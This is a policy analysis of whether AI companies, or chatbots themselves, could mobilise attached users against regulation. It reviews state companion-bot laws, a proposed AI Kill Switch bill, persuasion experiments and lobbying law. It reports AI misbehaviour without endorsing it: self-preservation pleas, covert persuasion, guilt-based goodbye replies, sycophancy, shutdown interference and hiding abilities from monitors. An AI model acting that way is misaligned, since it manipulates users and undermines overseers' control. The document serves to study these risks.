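Government rules have caused only some of the losses that attached users have suffered. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a platform changed or ended users' relationships with a chatbot. It attributes 15 to safety or compliance, 11 to commercial or organizational reasons and 5 to product development, counting one event twice. The safety or compliance group includes changes that companies made on their own judgment, or because of copyright claims and app store policies, so government rules caused fewer than half of the 30.

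For 19 of these events, Do and colleagues also analyzed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the changes. Several kinds of distress rose more when users lost something their relationship relied on. Restrictions on what users could discuss or role-play counted as such a loss, even if the service stayed open, but removing an iPhone app did not if users could still reach the same companion on the web.

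These results may overstate how much users mind a typical change. Except for shutdowns and complete losses of access, Do and colleagues included only changes that had already drawn documented complaints.

### Orders to withdraw a model

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can already request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission may first hold talks with the company and accept binding commitments to reduce the model's risk. A company that ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

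The Act's definition of systemic risk covers harm to public health and to society as a whole, so the Commission could conceivably bring a case about emotional dependence on a very capable model. Europeans who loved the model would have little influence over the Commission, because voters do not elect its members directly. The company could also withdraw the model only in Europe, and its American users would then have nothing to protest.

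In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a similar power in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems (Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026)). The House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to suspend or shut down a model after a "covered incident." It would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

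Covered incidents include a model interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its abilities or actions from monitors, or pursuing goals its developer did not intend. They also include unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. None of these categories covers emotional dependence. The government could try to apply the clause on deaths to suicides among a chatbot's users, but it would have to show that the model caused them.

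Users would notice a shutdown the next time they opened the app. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but a request to the department would not suspend the order. A company that defied the order could be fined up to $20 million a day. It would also have to preserve the model's weights, which would give users something to campaign for.

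The bill would even require the company, as far as practicable, to tell each of those users about the order and how it might affect them. Nothing in the bill stops the company from adding a request to call Congress, which would reach attached users just as they learned of their loss.

Companies usually retire models themselves, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and attached users then oppose the company. A government order to withdraw a model could unite the two, but only if the company still wanted to sell it. A company has the most to lose when the order covers its newest model, while many users are fondest of an older one. If a regulator had ordered GPT-4o off the market in January 2026, OpenAI would have avoided blame for a decision it had already made. The interests of OpenAI and its users would have been much closer a year earlier, when GPT-4o was still ChatGPT's default model and people had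 been using it for months.

Some attachment can form faster than that. In a randomized trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each week they rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Their ratings rose by about two points a week on a 100-point scale, mostly because of a jump in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye. Presumably few of them would have called a legislator about losing the chatbot, but people may not realize how attached they are until someone is about to take it away.

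### Age checks, crisis protocols and manipulative design

Adults would notice an age check when an app first asked for proof, but most would lose little by passing it. The main loss would be privacy, since an identity document could link intimate conversations to a person's name. Only 31% of the companion users in the Elon survey had a lot of or complete trust that their conversations with AI were private.

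OpenAI has its own reason to accept age checks. When it announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said it was working toward a version of ChatGPT for adults and had introduced age prediction in most markets to support it. If the company can tell who is an adult, it can allow adults more freedom. Adults attached to ChatGPT might then prefer an age check to restrictions designed for teenagers but applied to everyone.

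Crisis protocols require a chatbot to recognize signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help. Users would notice only when the subject came up, which for some happens often. One companion user in the Elon survey described AI as a place to vent suicidal feelings "without fear of judgment or action." A chatbot that kept urging this person to call a crisis line would no longer serve that purpose. The user might object strongly, but many legislators would see the objection as a reason to support the protocol.

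OpenAI would also find it awkward to oppose a law requiring safeguards against emotional reliance. In October 2025, it estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut unsatisfactory responses in conversations about emotional reliance by about 80%, and it presented this as a safety achievement. It also trains its models to encourage contact with other people. Complying with a law that required similar measures would cost OpenAI relatively little, and the law would also bind competitors that had done less.

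Limits on manipulative design could cost companies more, because a trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that warmer chatbots increase users' interest in AI companionship, which some companies sell. The researchers adjusted the internal workings of an open-weight model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking." The warmest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and took a personal interest in the user, while the coldest were formal. Participants randomly assigned to a warmer version were more interested in seeking AI companionship in the future, by about six points out of 100.

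Users gained much less from the warmth. Participants found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging in the first conversation but only 4 points more by the twentieth, partly because people grew to like the colder ones. The warmer versions were no more helpful overall and did not improve participants' emotional or social health. If a law made chatbots less personal, users would notice within a conversation or two, but their irritation might fade before a campaign made much progress.

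The trial may underestimate how much attached users would object. Its participants did not choose their chatbot, and a person who has confided in the same persona for two years may never get used to a colder one. Other users would welcome some limits. In the Elon survey, 35% of companion users said their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much, and 27% said it sometimes wanted to keep them talking. If a company asked these users to write to legislators in their own words, some of the letters could support the rule, as may have happened to Uber when its riders asked for safer rides.

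By contrast, safety rules for frontier models, the most capable AI systems, mostly concern work that users never see. The Kill Switch bill, for example, would require companies to report a covered incident within 15 days and to stay technically able to shut a model down. Users' conversations would not change when such a rule took effect.

To rally users against a frontier rule, a company would have to predict a loss, as Uber did when it warned of 25-minute waits. It could warn that the rule would delay better models or drive them out of the state. This might worry people who use AI for work, but it is a poor argument for someone who loves an old model, because the company might keep that model longer if new ones came more slowly.

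### Limits on personas

Twelve American states have passed laws on companion chatbots. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in effect. The other nine, in Washington, Oregon, Idaho, Colorado, Nebraska, Iowa, Georgia, Connecticut and Rhode Island, will follow in 2027. In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, the lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) sort the laws' main provisions into four groups: disclosure that the user is talking to an AI, protections for minors, crisis protocols, and restrictions on chatbots that pose as professionals.

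All 12 laws require disclosure and crisis protocols, and all but New York's and Rhode Island's add duties toward minors. These duties generally include reasonable measures to block sexually explicit content, prevent emotional manipulation and rewards for longer use, and give parents some control. Connecticut also forbids a company to offer minors a companion chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions. Colorado and Georgia require companies to estimate users' ages, although in Georgia the duty depends on the risk that a user could reach sexually explicit features.

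The duties toward minors could end some teenagers' relationships with a persona, so teenagers have the most reason to protest. The number of attached teenagers is as uncertain as the number of attached adults. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) reports a Pew survey in which 12% of American teenagers used chatbots for emotional support or advice. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites another survey, in which 52% regularly used AI for companionship. Whatever the number, teenagers would make poor lobbyists, as Character.AI's teenage users would have.

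Adults would lose much less. Some states require chatbots to remind users repeatedly during long conversations that they are talking to an AI, which could spoil a role-play. Washington's law requires companies to prevent chatbots from expressly telling any user that they are human, while several other states require this only for minors. Therapist personas are at greater risk because several of the 12 laws bar AI from posing as a mental health professional, as do at least eight other laws that deal only with mental health chatbots. Colorado's law extends this to dietitians and attorneys.

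None of the four groups of duties that Tobey and colleagues describe stops an adult from having an AI friend or partner. An adult would probably notice a disclosure reminder in the first long conversation, but the persona would remain. Disclosure also costs the company little. The company would gain little from a public fight over one on-screen sentence, and it would have to explain why its customers should not see that sentence.

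A ban on romantic personas for adults would be much easier to campaign against, since people would lose a partner the day it took effect. In the Elon survey, 9% of companion users had used AI for romantic chat in the past six months. That is about 2.4% of adult internet users, or nearly 15,000 people per congressional district, though many of them were probably curious. The ban could threaten a specialized companion app's whole business, but a company like OpenAI could comply and keep most of its customers, much as ByteDance and Alibaba did when China restricted human-like chatbots.

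Supporters of such a ban could also count on some public sympathy. In June 2026, Pew asked 3,488 American adults about people who use chatbots to cope with loneliness. Thirty-nine percent thought chatbots did more to hurt such people and 19% thought chatbots did more to help, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026).

### What the company stands to gain or lose

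The table compares what attached adults and the company have at stake under each kind of rule. The ban on romantic personas is hypothetical.

| Rule | What attached adults would lose | When they would notice | The company's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to withdraw a model | The model and perhaps the persona | At once | Matches users' if it still wants to sell the model |
| Age checks | Some privacy | At the first check | Mixed, since checks allow more freedom for adults |
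| Crisis protocols | Uninterrupted talk about suicide | When the subject comes up | Little reason to resist |
| Limits on manipulative design | Some warmth and flattery | Within a few conversations | Reason to resist, but users are divided |
| Frontier safety rules | Almost nothing | Perhaps never | Often a strong reason to resist, which users don't share |
| Disclosure | An uninterrupted role-play | In a long conversation | Little reason to resist |
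| Ban on romantic personas for adults | The relationship | At once | Matches users' if companions are its main business |

Even where the interests match, a campaign could hurt the company in court. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* reports that a court has combined mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California. If OpenAI asked users to save a model because they could not bear to lose it, lawyers for the families could show a jury that message as evidence that the company knew about users' dependence and tried to profit from it. An appeal about work or accessibility would be safer, but it would not draw on the emotional attachment that makes these users worth mobilizing.

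Attached users can also leave a platform. Participants in *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, had moved their companions from ChatGPT to Claude, Grok, Gemini, Le Chat or a model on their own computer. Some doubted that the companion would survive the move intact. One reported that a companion on Grok still said the same things, "maybe a little less poetic." In *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026), some users described a companion as separate from the platform it ran on and treated the platform as an enemy, which gives them little reason to defend the company.

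The #keep4o protesters seem to have been less willing to switch chatbots, since Lai found relatively few posts about taking a companion elsewhere. But people who were happy with a new chatbot had less reason to post under that hashtag. Wu points to research on other online services, where people stay because they cannot take their data or habits with them. In the Elon survey, 53% of companion users regularly used only one chatbot, so nearly half already had another one to turn to.

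If a government forces one company to withdraw its model, the company has a strong reason to fight because its customers may go to a competitor, but those customers have less reason to fight because they can switch. If a rule covers every chatbot, users have fewer places to go and more reason to protest, but the company doesn't have to worry about losing them to a competitor that can still offer what the rule forbids.

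Even then, users could turn to open-weight models, which they can run at home. The Kill Switch bill would still allow this because it exempts people who run a model only for personal use. Running a model at home takes some technical skill, and a copy of a persona may not feel like the original. But the users most determined to keep a companion are also the most likely to make the effort, so a company that wanted to organize a protest would lose some of its best recruits.

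## Could chatbots themselves recruit their users?

When Uber wanted New Yorkers to email the mayor, it showed every rider the same message, and riders who doubted it had nobody to ask. A chatbot could answer questions, fit its argument to each user, and draw on earlier conversations, and the user might already trust it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an experiment with British adults, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive on political issues than a fixed message written by AI, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive.

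A company could instruct its chatbot to campaign. A chatbot could also argue for its maker or its own survival without instruction. A user could also ask it for help writing to an official.

Helping a user write a letter is the least troubling of these, because the user has already decided what to ask for. It could still change how officials read their mail. Congressional staff say they give individually written letters far more weight than identical ones, and a chatbot can produce a different letter for every user in seconds. Such letters might work well at first, but once officials knew how many people wrote this way, they could infer little from an original letter about how much its sender cared.

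### Chatbots instructed to persuade

The most relevant experiments tested whether a chatbot could get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults and assigned them at random to real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. Most participants chatted for about seven minutes with a model instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. The rest chatted about a neutral topic, such as recycling. To sign, people had to go to a separate page and enter their name and email address. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 points in the second.

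These gains came mostly from people who already supported the petition. An AI company would find this encouraging, since attached users already want to keep their chatbot and only need prompting to act. The strategies that changed the most opinions did not produce the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. Letting the model combine all the strategies produced the most signatures, at 23.7 points.

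But signing a petition is easy. In the first study, participants could also raise money for the organization behind the petition by clicking on the screen up to 100 times. The persuasive conversations added only 2.3 clicks on average, and the effect was not statistically significant when the child poverty petition was excluded. Calling a legislator's office is harder than either task. The researchers paid people to chat, and they suspect that the main difficulty outside a study would be getting anyone to engage. That would be less of a problem for a company whose users already talk to its chatbot every day, although people who came for help with a recipe might resent a conversation about a bill.

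In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in experiments with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position before and after a text conversation. On a 100-point scale, the models shifted opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In another experiment, a model increased charity donations, relative to a neutral conversation, by over three times as much as canvassers did.

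The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they supply. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practiced against them. Whether participants thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false. Reporters and officials could dispute Uber's prediction of 25-minute waits because it was public, but a chatbot could make dozens of such claims to each user in private.

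The effects fade, though estimates of how fast vary. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found 36% to 42% of the effect remaining after a month. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reported an experiment on immigration with 5,198 people. The chatbot was about as persuasive as human-made campaign material, and a little over half of its effect remained after five weeks. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in their policy experiments five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

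A fading effect would not matter much to a company that needs a burst of emails before a vote. Uber's "de Blasio" view, for example, had been running for only six days when the mayor settled. Keeping users politically active for years would probably take repeated conversations, and it is still unclear whether repetition makes the effect last.

These experiments may also overstate what a company could achieve with its own users. Participants in the comparison with debaters did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine, whereas ChatGPT's users would know that OpenAI's product was discussing a bill that affected OpenAI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short warning before the conversation helped protect participants against persuasion. In one study, some participants also learned the chatbot's specific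 motives. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine a campaigner or a chatbot contacting them about a political issue, and found a penalty for using AI and another for trying to persuade. A company could therefore lose some goodwill by campaigning openly through its chatbot, and would risk a scandal if it hid its purpose.

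### Does attachment make people easier to persuade?

There is very little direct evidence on this. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) argues that AI companions are likely to be more persuasive than ordinary chatbots because they may know intimate details about their users, who are attached to them. The prediction is reasonable, but the paper infers it from other research and does not test it.

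Experiments that test warmth and personalization separately give only weak support to the idea that a relationship with a chatbot makes it more persuasive. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which fitting political arguments to a person's background or opinions had a small effect compared with changing the model, its training or its rhetorical strategy. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people whether a fictional city should approve a flood-protection budget that experts had recommended. An assistant then argued against the experts. Some participants got a warm version that praised their questions and used emojis, and some got explanations tied to their job or hobbies. Each feature alone made the assistant less persuasive than a plain, neutral version, and the two together made it no more persuasive than the plain one.

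People who trusted the assistant more were also more persuaded, so attachment may matter. Responses to an unfamiliar chatbot that says "Great question" are a poor guide to how people would respond to a companion they have confided in for a year.

The month-long British trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closer to a real relationship. Participants who talked to a warmer chatbot came to rely on it slightly more, by 2.7 points on a 100-point measure that included acting on its advice. Letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes. Neither result shows that these participants would follow its advice on politics. A better test would give people a warm or a cold chatbot for several weeks, then have both versions argue for the same petition.

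### Emotional appeals at goodbye

Some companion apps already produce emotional appeals that serve a company's interests. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, used GPT-4o to simulate users on six apps and sent 200 goodbyes to each. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies used guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user from leaving, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, produced no such replies, so a companion app can evidently work without them. The audit cannot show whether the other companies asked for these replies or whether their models learned to produce them in training.

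The researchers then had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Participants sent an average of 0.23 further messages after a neutral farewell, and 3.6 if the companion replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they left. Curiosity explained much of that increase. Needy or controlling replies also kept people writing, partly out of anger. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the results. In a separate experiment, replies like "I exist solely for you" made people more inclined to quit the app and criticize it, but the promise of one more thing did not.

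This is good evidence that a chatbot's wording can delay someone who is about to leave. But participants stayed for another minute or two on average, a much smaller step than contacting an official. They had also only just started using the companion. A further experiment found no difference between 5 and 15 minutes of earlier conversation, but neither is long enough to form much of a bond. The irritation at needy replies suggests that a chatbot begging users to save it from regulators could put off casual users, though attached users might react differently.

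### Personas that plead for themselves

Some chatbots, apparently without instruction, have produced messages that could lead users to defend them. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), research assistants noted that GPT-4o had claimed to be conscious and told a user to "stay with me," and that GPT-5 avoided claiming consciousness.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* analyzes 391,562 messages from conversations between chatbots and 19 people who had reported psychological harm from them. About 21% of the chatbots' messages claimed or implied that the chatbot was sentient. All 19 users treated a chatbot as a person at some point, and users often feared that a company would erase theirs. These fears seemed to contribute to delusions about AI developers, such as one user's belief that OpenAI was committing genocide.

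Many of the 19 users came from a support group, so the study cannot show how common such beliefs are. It also cannot establish whether the users or the chatbots started them. Chatbots were more likely to claim sentience soon after a user had treated them as a person, so users and chatbots may have encouraged each other. The users also turned against the developer, which is awkward for a company hoping to recruit defenders.

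The closest thing to a chatbot recruiting campaigners appears in a LessWrong forum essay, *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), which describes chatbot personas that persuade users to promote certain interests, including the creation of more such personas. According to a summary in CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, these users start online communities, publish manifestos and often become advocates for AI rights, above all a right to memory and continuity.

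Lopez drew on public posts, which cannot show how many users behave this way or whether the user or the persona was leading. Lopez also considered many cases fairly harmless. A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggested that users may see themselves as giving humanitarian aid to fellow sentient beings. If so, they could be acting on their own values even if they are mistaken about the chatbot.

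*Lost in Delusion* (2026) includes simulated users who want to "free" or "protect" a chatbot by contacting companies or writing manifestos, but the researchers wrote these roles themselves, so they are not evidence of real campaigns. Lai studied #keep4o posts on X, not users' private conversations with GPT-4o, so that work cannot show whether the chatbot encouraged anyone to protest.

None of these cases involves a chatbot urging users to oppose a law on its maker's behalf. A persona that pleads not to be shut down may not even help its maker, which will probably want to retire the model one day.

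### Suleyman, Caviola and AI rights

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, expects such pleas to have political consequences. His "central worry," in an August 2025 essay quoted by Willison, is that people will believe in the illusion of conscious AI so strongly that they will campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. In *Seemingly conscious AI is coming*, Suleyman (2025) calls it a distraction to ask whether AI can really be conscious, because the appearance is enough to cause the problem. He wants companies to build AI that always presents itself as AI and never claims to have feelings or to want a life of its own. Microsoft also has a commercial reason to dislike AI rights, because they could limit what it does with its products.

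Lucius Caviola, a social scientist at Cambridge, argues in the essay *AI rights will divide us* that emotional bonds with humanlike AI may drive some people to demand rights for it, while others consider such rights too costly or risky. A later chapter, *AI Consciousness Will Divide Society*, argues that experts and the public are already split and that society is unlikely to converge on an answer. Undark's *A Culture War is Brewing Over Moral Concern for AI* (2025) also predicts a split, which it expects to follow ideological lines.

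Suleyman and Caviola both expect people to campaign for AI rights, but they disagree about how to prepare. Several American states have moved to ban legal status for AI. Caviola argues that it is too early for such bans in an article listed in AI Frontiers' *Lucius Caviola*. The philosopher Robert Long also gives a reason to reject Suleyman's design rule. According to *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle*, Long thinks people should treat models' reports about their feelings with caution but still ask, because the answers may mean more as models improve. Training a model never to claim feelings would prevent it from giving a useful answer, but a model free to claim them could win supporters whether or not the claims were true.

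Evidence about public opinion supports part of Suleyman's prediction. Kirk and colleagues cite global surveys in which a third of people had at some point felt that an AI seemed conscious. In their trial, using a warmer chatbot for a month, rather than a colder one, raised participants' belief that AI really is conscious by about 5 points out of 100. A single conversation had no clear effect. Most participants still did not believe that AI is conscious, and someone who does may never campaign for anything. But the trial suggests that a company can influence this belief through its chatbot's personality, without mentioning politics.

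### Written rules and actual behavior

Companies have already shaped what their chatbots say about politics. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* reports that xAI's chatbot Grok had instructions restricting mentions of Elon Musk, the company's owner, and President Trump, and that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 misrepresents topics such as the status of Taiwan. Neither example involves asking users to contact officials. But a company could influence a debate by having its chatbot argue one side more persuasively whenever someone asked about a bill, and this would be much harder to notice than a pop-up.

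OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules against much of this. Late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, ruled out using the models for large-scale manipulation or to erode participation in civic processes. They also barred the models from pursuing OpenAI's revenue or their own survival as goals. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude forbids manipulation that exploits people's psychological weaknesses. Under it, Claude should give Anthropic's interests no special weight when it informs or advises people, but should consider harm that its own conduct could cause the company.

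These documents are useful because outsiders can hold the companies to them, but the companies can rewrite the rules and they decide what counts as manipulation. OpenAI might consider an openly labeled appeal to call Congress acceptable. Models also don't always follow the rules. OpenAI's Model Spec already barred models from flattering users when the company released a GPT-4o update that it had to withdraw for flattery in April 2025. In petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues instructed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to hide their persuasive aim, and results were broadly consistent across models. The causes were mostly charitable and the researchers had ethical approval, but the experiments show that a written policy does not guarantee that a model will refuse to persuade people covertly.

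Tests of behavior are therefore better evidence. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes prompts about a model's own shutdown, some from upset users. In one, the user has just learned that "they're deleting you next week" and says the assistant has helped them through a lot. Researchers could count how often a model comforts such a user and how often it encourages them to fight the decision. To test whether a chatbot favors its maker, they could ask it about a bill that would hurt that company and a similar bill that would hurt a competitor, then compare the answers.

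## What does the law require of companies that mobilize users, and is the practice legitimate?

American law lets a company ask its users to lobby, and federal law often doesn't require it to report doing so. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 makes companies register when their employees contact federal officials directly. A company that only appealed to the public could spend any amount without registering, as the Congressional Research Service's *Grassroots Lobbying* explained in 2008.

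Large technology companies usually have to register anyway because they also lobby directly. A company must register once it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying and has an employee who contacts officials more than once and spends at least a fifth of their time lobbying, according to the *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate, 2025). A registered company can choose which definition of lobbying to use when it calculates its quarterly spending. The tax code's definition includes appeals to the public about federal and state legislation, while the Act's own definition leaves them out, according to a presentation on lobbying reports by Gross (2025). Even a company that uses the tax definition reports only a total, so readers can't tell how much of it paid for messages to users.

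In 2007 the Senate considered requiring reports on paid efforts to get the public to contact Congress, but voted 55 to 43 to drop the idea. The Roll Call opinion piece *Senate Does Right by Grass-roots Lobbyists* (2007) defended the decision against critics who called the omission a "major deficiency." The proposal would have covered registered lobbyists and outside firms that clients paid more than a set amount to mobilize the public. A company with no registered lobbyists could still have had its own staff message its users without reporting it.

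### Harriss and the organized letter

The First Amendment protects both the company's appeal and the user's email, since it covers the freedom to speak and to petition the government. It also protects some deceptive campaigns. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to railroads' publicity campaign against trucking companies, even though the railroads had made much of it look like the work of independent groups. Courts would very probably strike down a law that banned messages like Uber's outright.

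A disclosure law is much more likely to survive a constitutional challenge. *United States v. Harriss* (1954) concerned people accused of failing to report their efforts to influence laws on farm prices, including a campaign to get others to write to Congress. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the lobbying law of 1946 but read it narrowly, to cover only direct communication with members of Congress. It counted an "artificially stimulated letter campaign" as direct pressure. Chief Justice Earl Warren reasoned that legislators cannot investigate every pressure on them, and that special interests could drown out the public while posing as its champions. He wrote that Congress had only required disclosure of who paid for such pressure, whom they hired and what they spent, and had not tried to ban it.

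The Court was judging the law as written, so it did not decide whether these defendants should have reported their letter campaign. Three justices dissented, objecting that the majority had rewritten the law to save it. But one of them, William Douglas, did not deny that Congress could require disclosure of the interests behind people who pretend to speak for the public.

Lower courts have since relied on Harriss to uphold state laws that cover appeals to the public. The case most like an app messaging its users involved the National Rifle Association, which had written to about 54,000 of its members in Minnesota and urged them to contact their legislators. A federal appeals court ruled in 1985 that the state could require the group to report this, even though the letters went only to members. Another appeals court suggested in 1996 that the public may need disclosure even more when pressure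 is indirect, because its source is harder to identify.

Courts are more protective of individuals' names. When Washington State's supreme court upheld reporting of grassroots campaigns in 1974, it refused to let the state demand a group's membership list. In 2021 the US Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state the names of their major donors. A law requiring a companion app to report its spending would therefore be more likely to survive a court challenge than one requiring it to list the users who responded. Many users would also stay silent if speaking up put them on a public list of people with AI partners.

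### New York, Canada and the European Union

Several states already require the reports that Congress rejected. Under the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, a message counts as grassroots lobbying if it refers to a government action such as a bill, takes a clear position on it, and includes a call to action. An electronic petition or a ready-made text message counts as a call to action, even if the company never explicitly asks anyone to use it. New York and California both set a spending threshold of $5,000, according to *Three Legal Considerations for Grassroots, Grasstops, and Public Affairs Campaigns* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Baltimore's threshold is $1,000.

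Canada's federal law bases its registration threshold on time spent lobbying rather than money. *Applicability of the Lobbying Act to Grass-roots Communications*, from the Office of the Commissioner of Lobbying of Canada, states that paid appeals to the public may require registration even if nobody contacts an official directly. Under the commissioner's *Significant part of duties registration threshold for organizations and corporations*, a company has had to register since January 2026 once its employees spend eight hours on lobbying, including such appeals, in any four weeks. The previous threshold was 32 hours a month.

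The European Union's Transparency Register also covers grassroots initiatives and communication campaigns aimed at EU institutions. Companies have no general legal duty to register, but they must do so for certain kinds of access, such as meetings with European commissioners. A company that relies on its users to lobby for it therefore has little reason to register.

Thresholds based on money or time work poorly for in-app messages. A mailing to 54,000 people in 1985 cost a lot in postage and printing, but a company can now message a million users with a few hours of work and almost no expense. The number of people who receive the message would better measure a campaign's size.

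### A companion app opposes a state bill

Suppose a company runs a companion app with 100,000 users in New York, and a bill in the state legislature would ban romantic personas for adults. The company shows those users a message that names the bill, urges them to oppose it, and opens a prepared email to their state senator. It also texts former subscribers and has its companions bring up the bill in conversation.

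Federal lobbying law covers contact with federal officials, so it would not require the company to register because of this campaign. New York's law would apply if the company spent more than $5,000. The companions' remarks would probably count too, because the state's definition includes encouraging even one person to contact an official and isn't limited to particular media. New York attributes every such message to a lobbyist, which can be an organization, so the company could not easily avoid responsibility by saying that the companion came up with the message.

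Users who sent the email would not become lobbyists, as long as they acted voluntarily and without compensation. The compensation condition could matter if the company offered a free month to everyone who wrote. Barry and Pollman report that in 2015 Uber offered free rides to people willing to join a protest at New York's City Hall, and T-shirts and sandwiches to passersby.

The federal Telephone Consumer Protection Act requires a company to get a person's consent before using an autodialer or an artificial voice to call their mobile phone, and regulators treat texts as calls. But in 2021 the Supreme Court limited the term "autodialer" to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator, so texts to a list of former customers usually fall outside the rule. A phone call in the companion's synthetic voice would need consent, because the Federal Communications Commission ruled in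 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The Act covers calls to telephone numbers, so it probably wouldn't apply to messages inside the app.

A company could also use private conversations to identify the users most likely to be upset by the ban. The United States has no general federal privacy law to prevent this, so users' protection would depend on state law and on what the company had promised them. In 2023 the counseling service BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the Federal Trade Commission accused it of sharing sensitive data for advertising despite promising to keep it private. A companion app could face a similar complaint if it had promised to use conversations only to run the service.

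European users would have stronger protection. The GDPR generally requires companies to use personal data only for purposes compatible with the one they collected it for, and it sets stricter conditions for data about health, sex life and political opinions. Since October 2025, a separate EU regulation on political advertising has required messages designed to influence legislation, including those a company produces itself, to carry a label naming the sponsor. Under the regulation, a company may use personal data to target such messages online only if the person supplied the data and separately consented to this use.

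Election law would not apply to a message that mentioned only the bill. If the company named a senator who was running for re-election, it might have to report the message as election advertising, depending on the timing and the medium. The law would not limit its spending unless it coordinated with a candidate. If the question were on the ballot, as Proposition 22 was in California, the company would have to report what it spent but could spend as much as it liked.

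These rules mostly concern who paid for a message and how it reached people, not whether it was true. Some states go further for lobbyists. The Maryland State Ethics Commission's *Lobbyists*, for example, describes standards that also address intentional misstatements of fact. It is unclear whether those standards would cover a prediction like Uber's 25-minute wait, which was disputable but came with a calculation.

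### The dispute over legitimacy

A campaign can comply with all of these laws and still be unfair to other citizens. Yates worries that officials mistake company-backed groups for independent ones, that the people a company puts forward are not typical of its users, and that companies will crowd other citizens out of hearings and consultations. The legal scholar Abbey Stemler writes in *Platform Advocacy and the Threat to Deliberative Democracy* (2018) that platforms exploit irrational behavior as well as asking openly for support.

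Hoersting and Smith (2009) defend grassroots lobbying as a conversation among citizens that leads them to talk to their representatives. They argue that professional lobbyists lose influence when legislators hear from more of the public. Barry and Pollman's account of companies like Uber gives this some support, since these companies try to make an issue as public as possible, and opponents can answer a public campaign more easily than a private meeting. But companies usually keep their lobbyists while they mobilize users, as Airbnb did, so the public campaign adds to their private influence.

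Hidden sponsorship is the easiest objection to uphold. An official who doesn't know that a company recruited and rehearsed a witness cannot judge the testimony properly. Defenders of the practice have no good reason to keep this from the official, but their concern about paperwork is fair. Burns (2026), in *Grassroots Lobbying in New York*, warns that well-meaning civic groups could unknowingly break the state's rules by putting the wrong sentence on a website. A threshold can spare small groups most of that burden.

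The complaint about unrepresentative participants is weaker, because every interest group, including a tenants' union, chooses its best speakers. But a platform differs from other groups because it has detailed records on all its users, which its opponents and the officials lack. A city council could ask Airbnb what share of its revenue came from hosts like those at the hearing. A legislature could ask a companion app how many of its users had tried to cut back.

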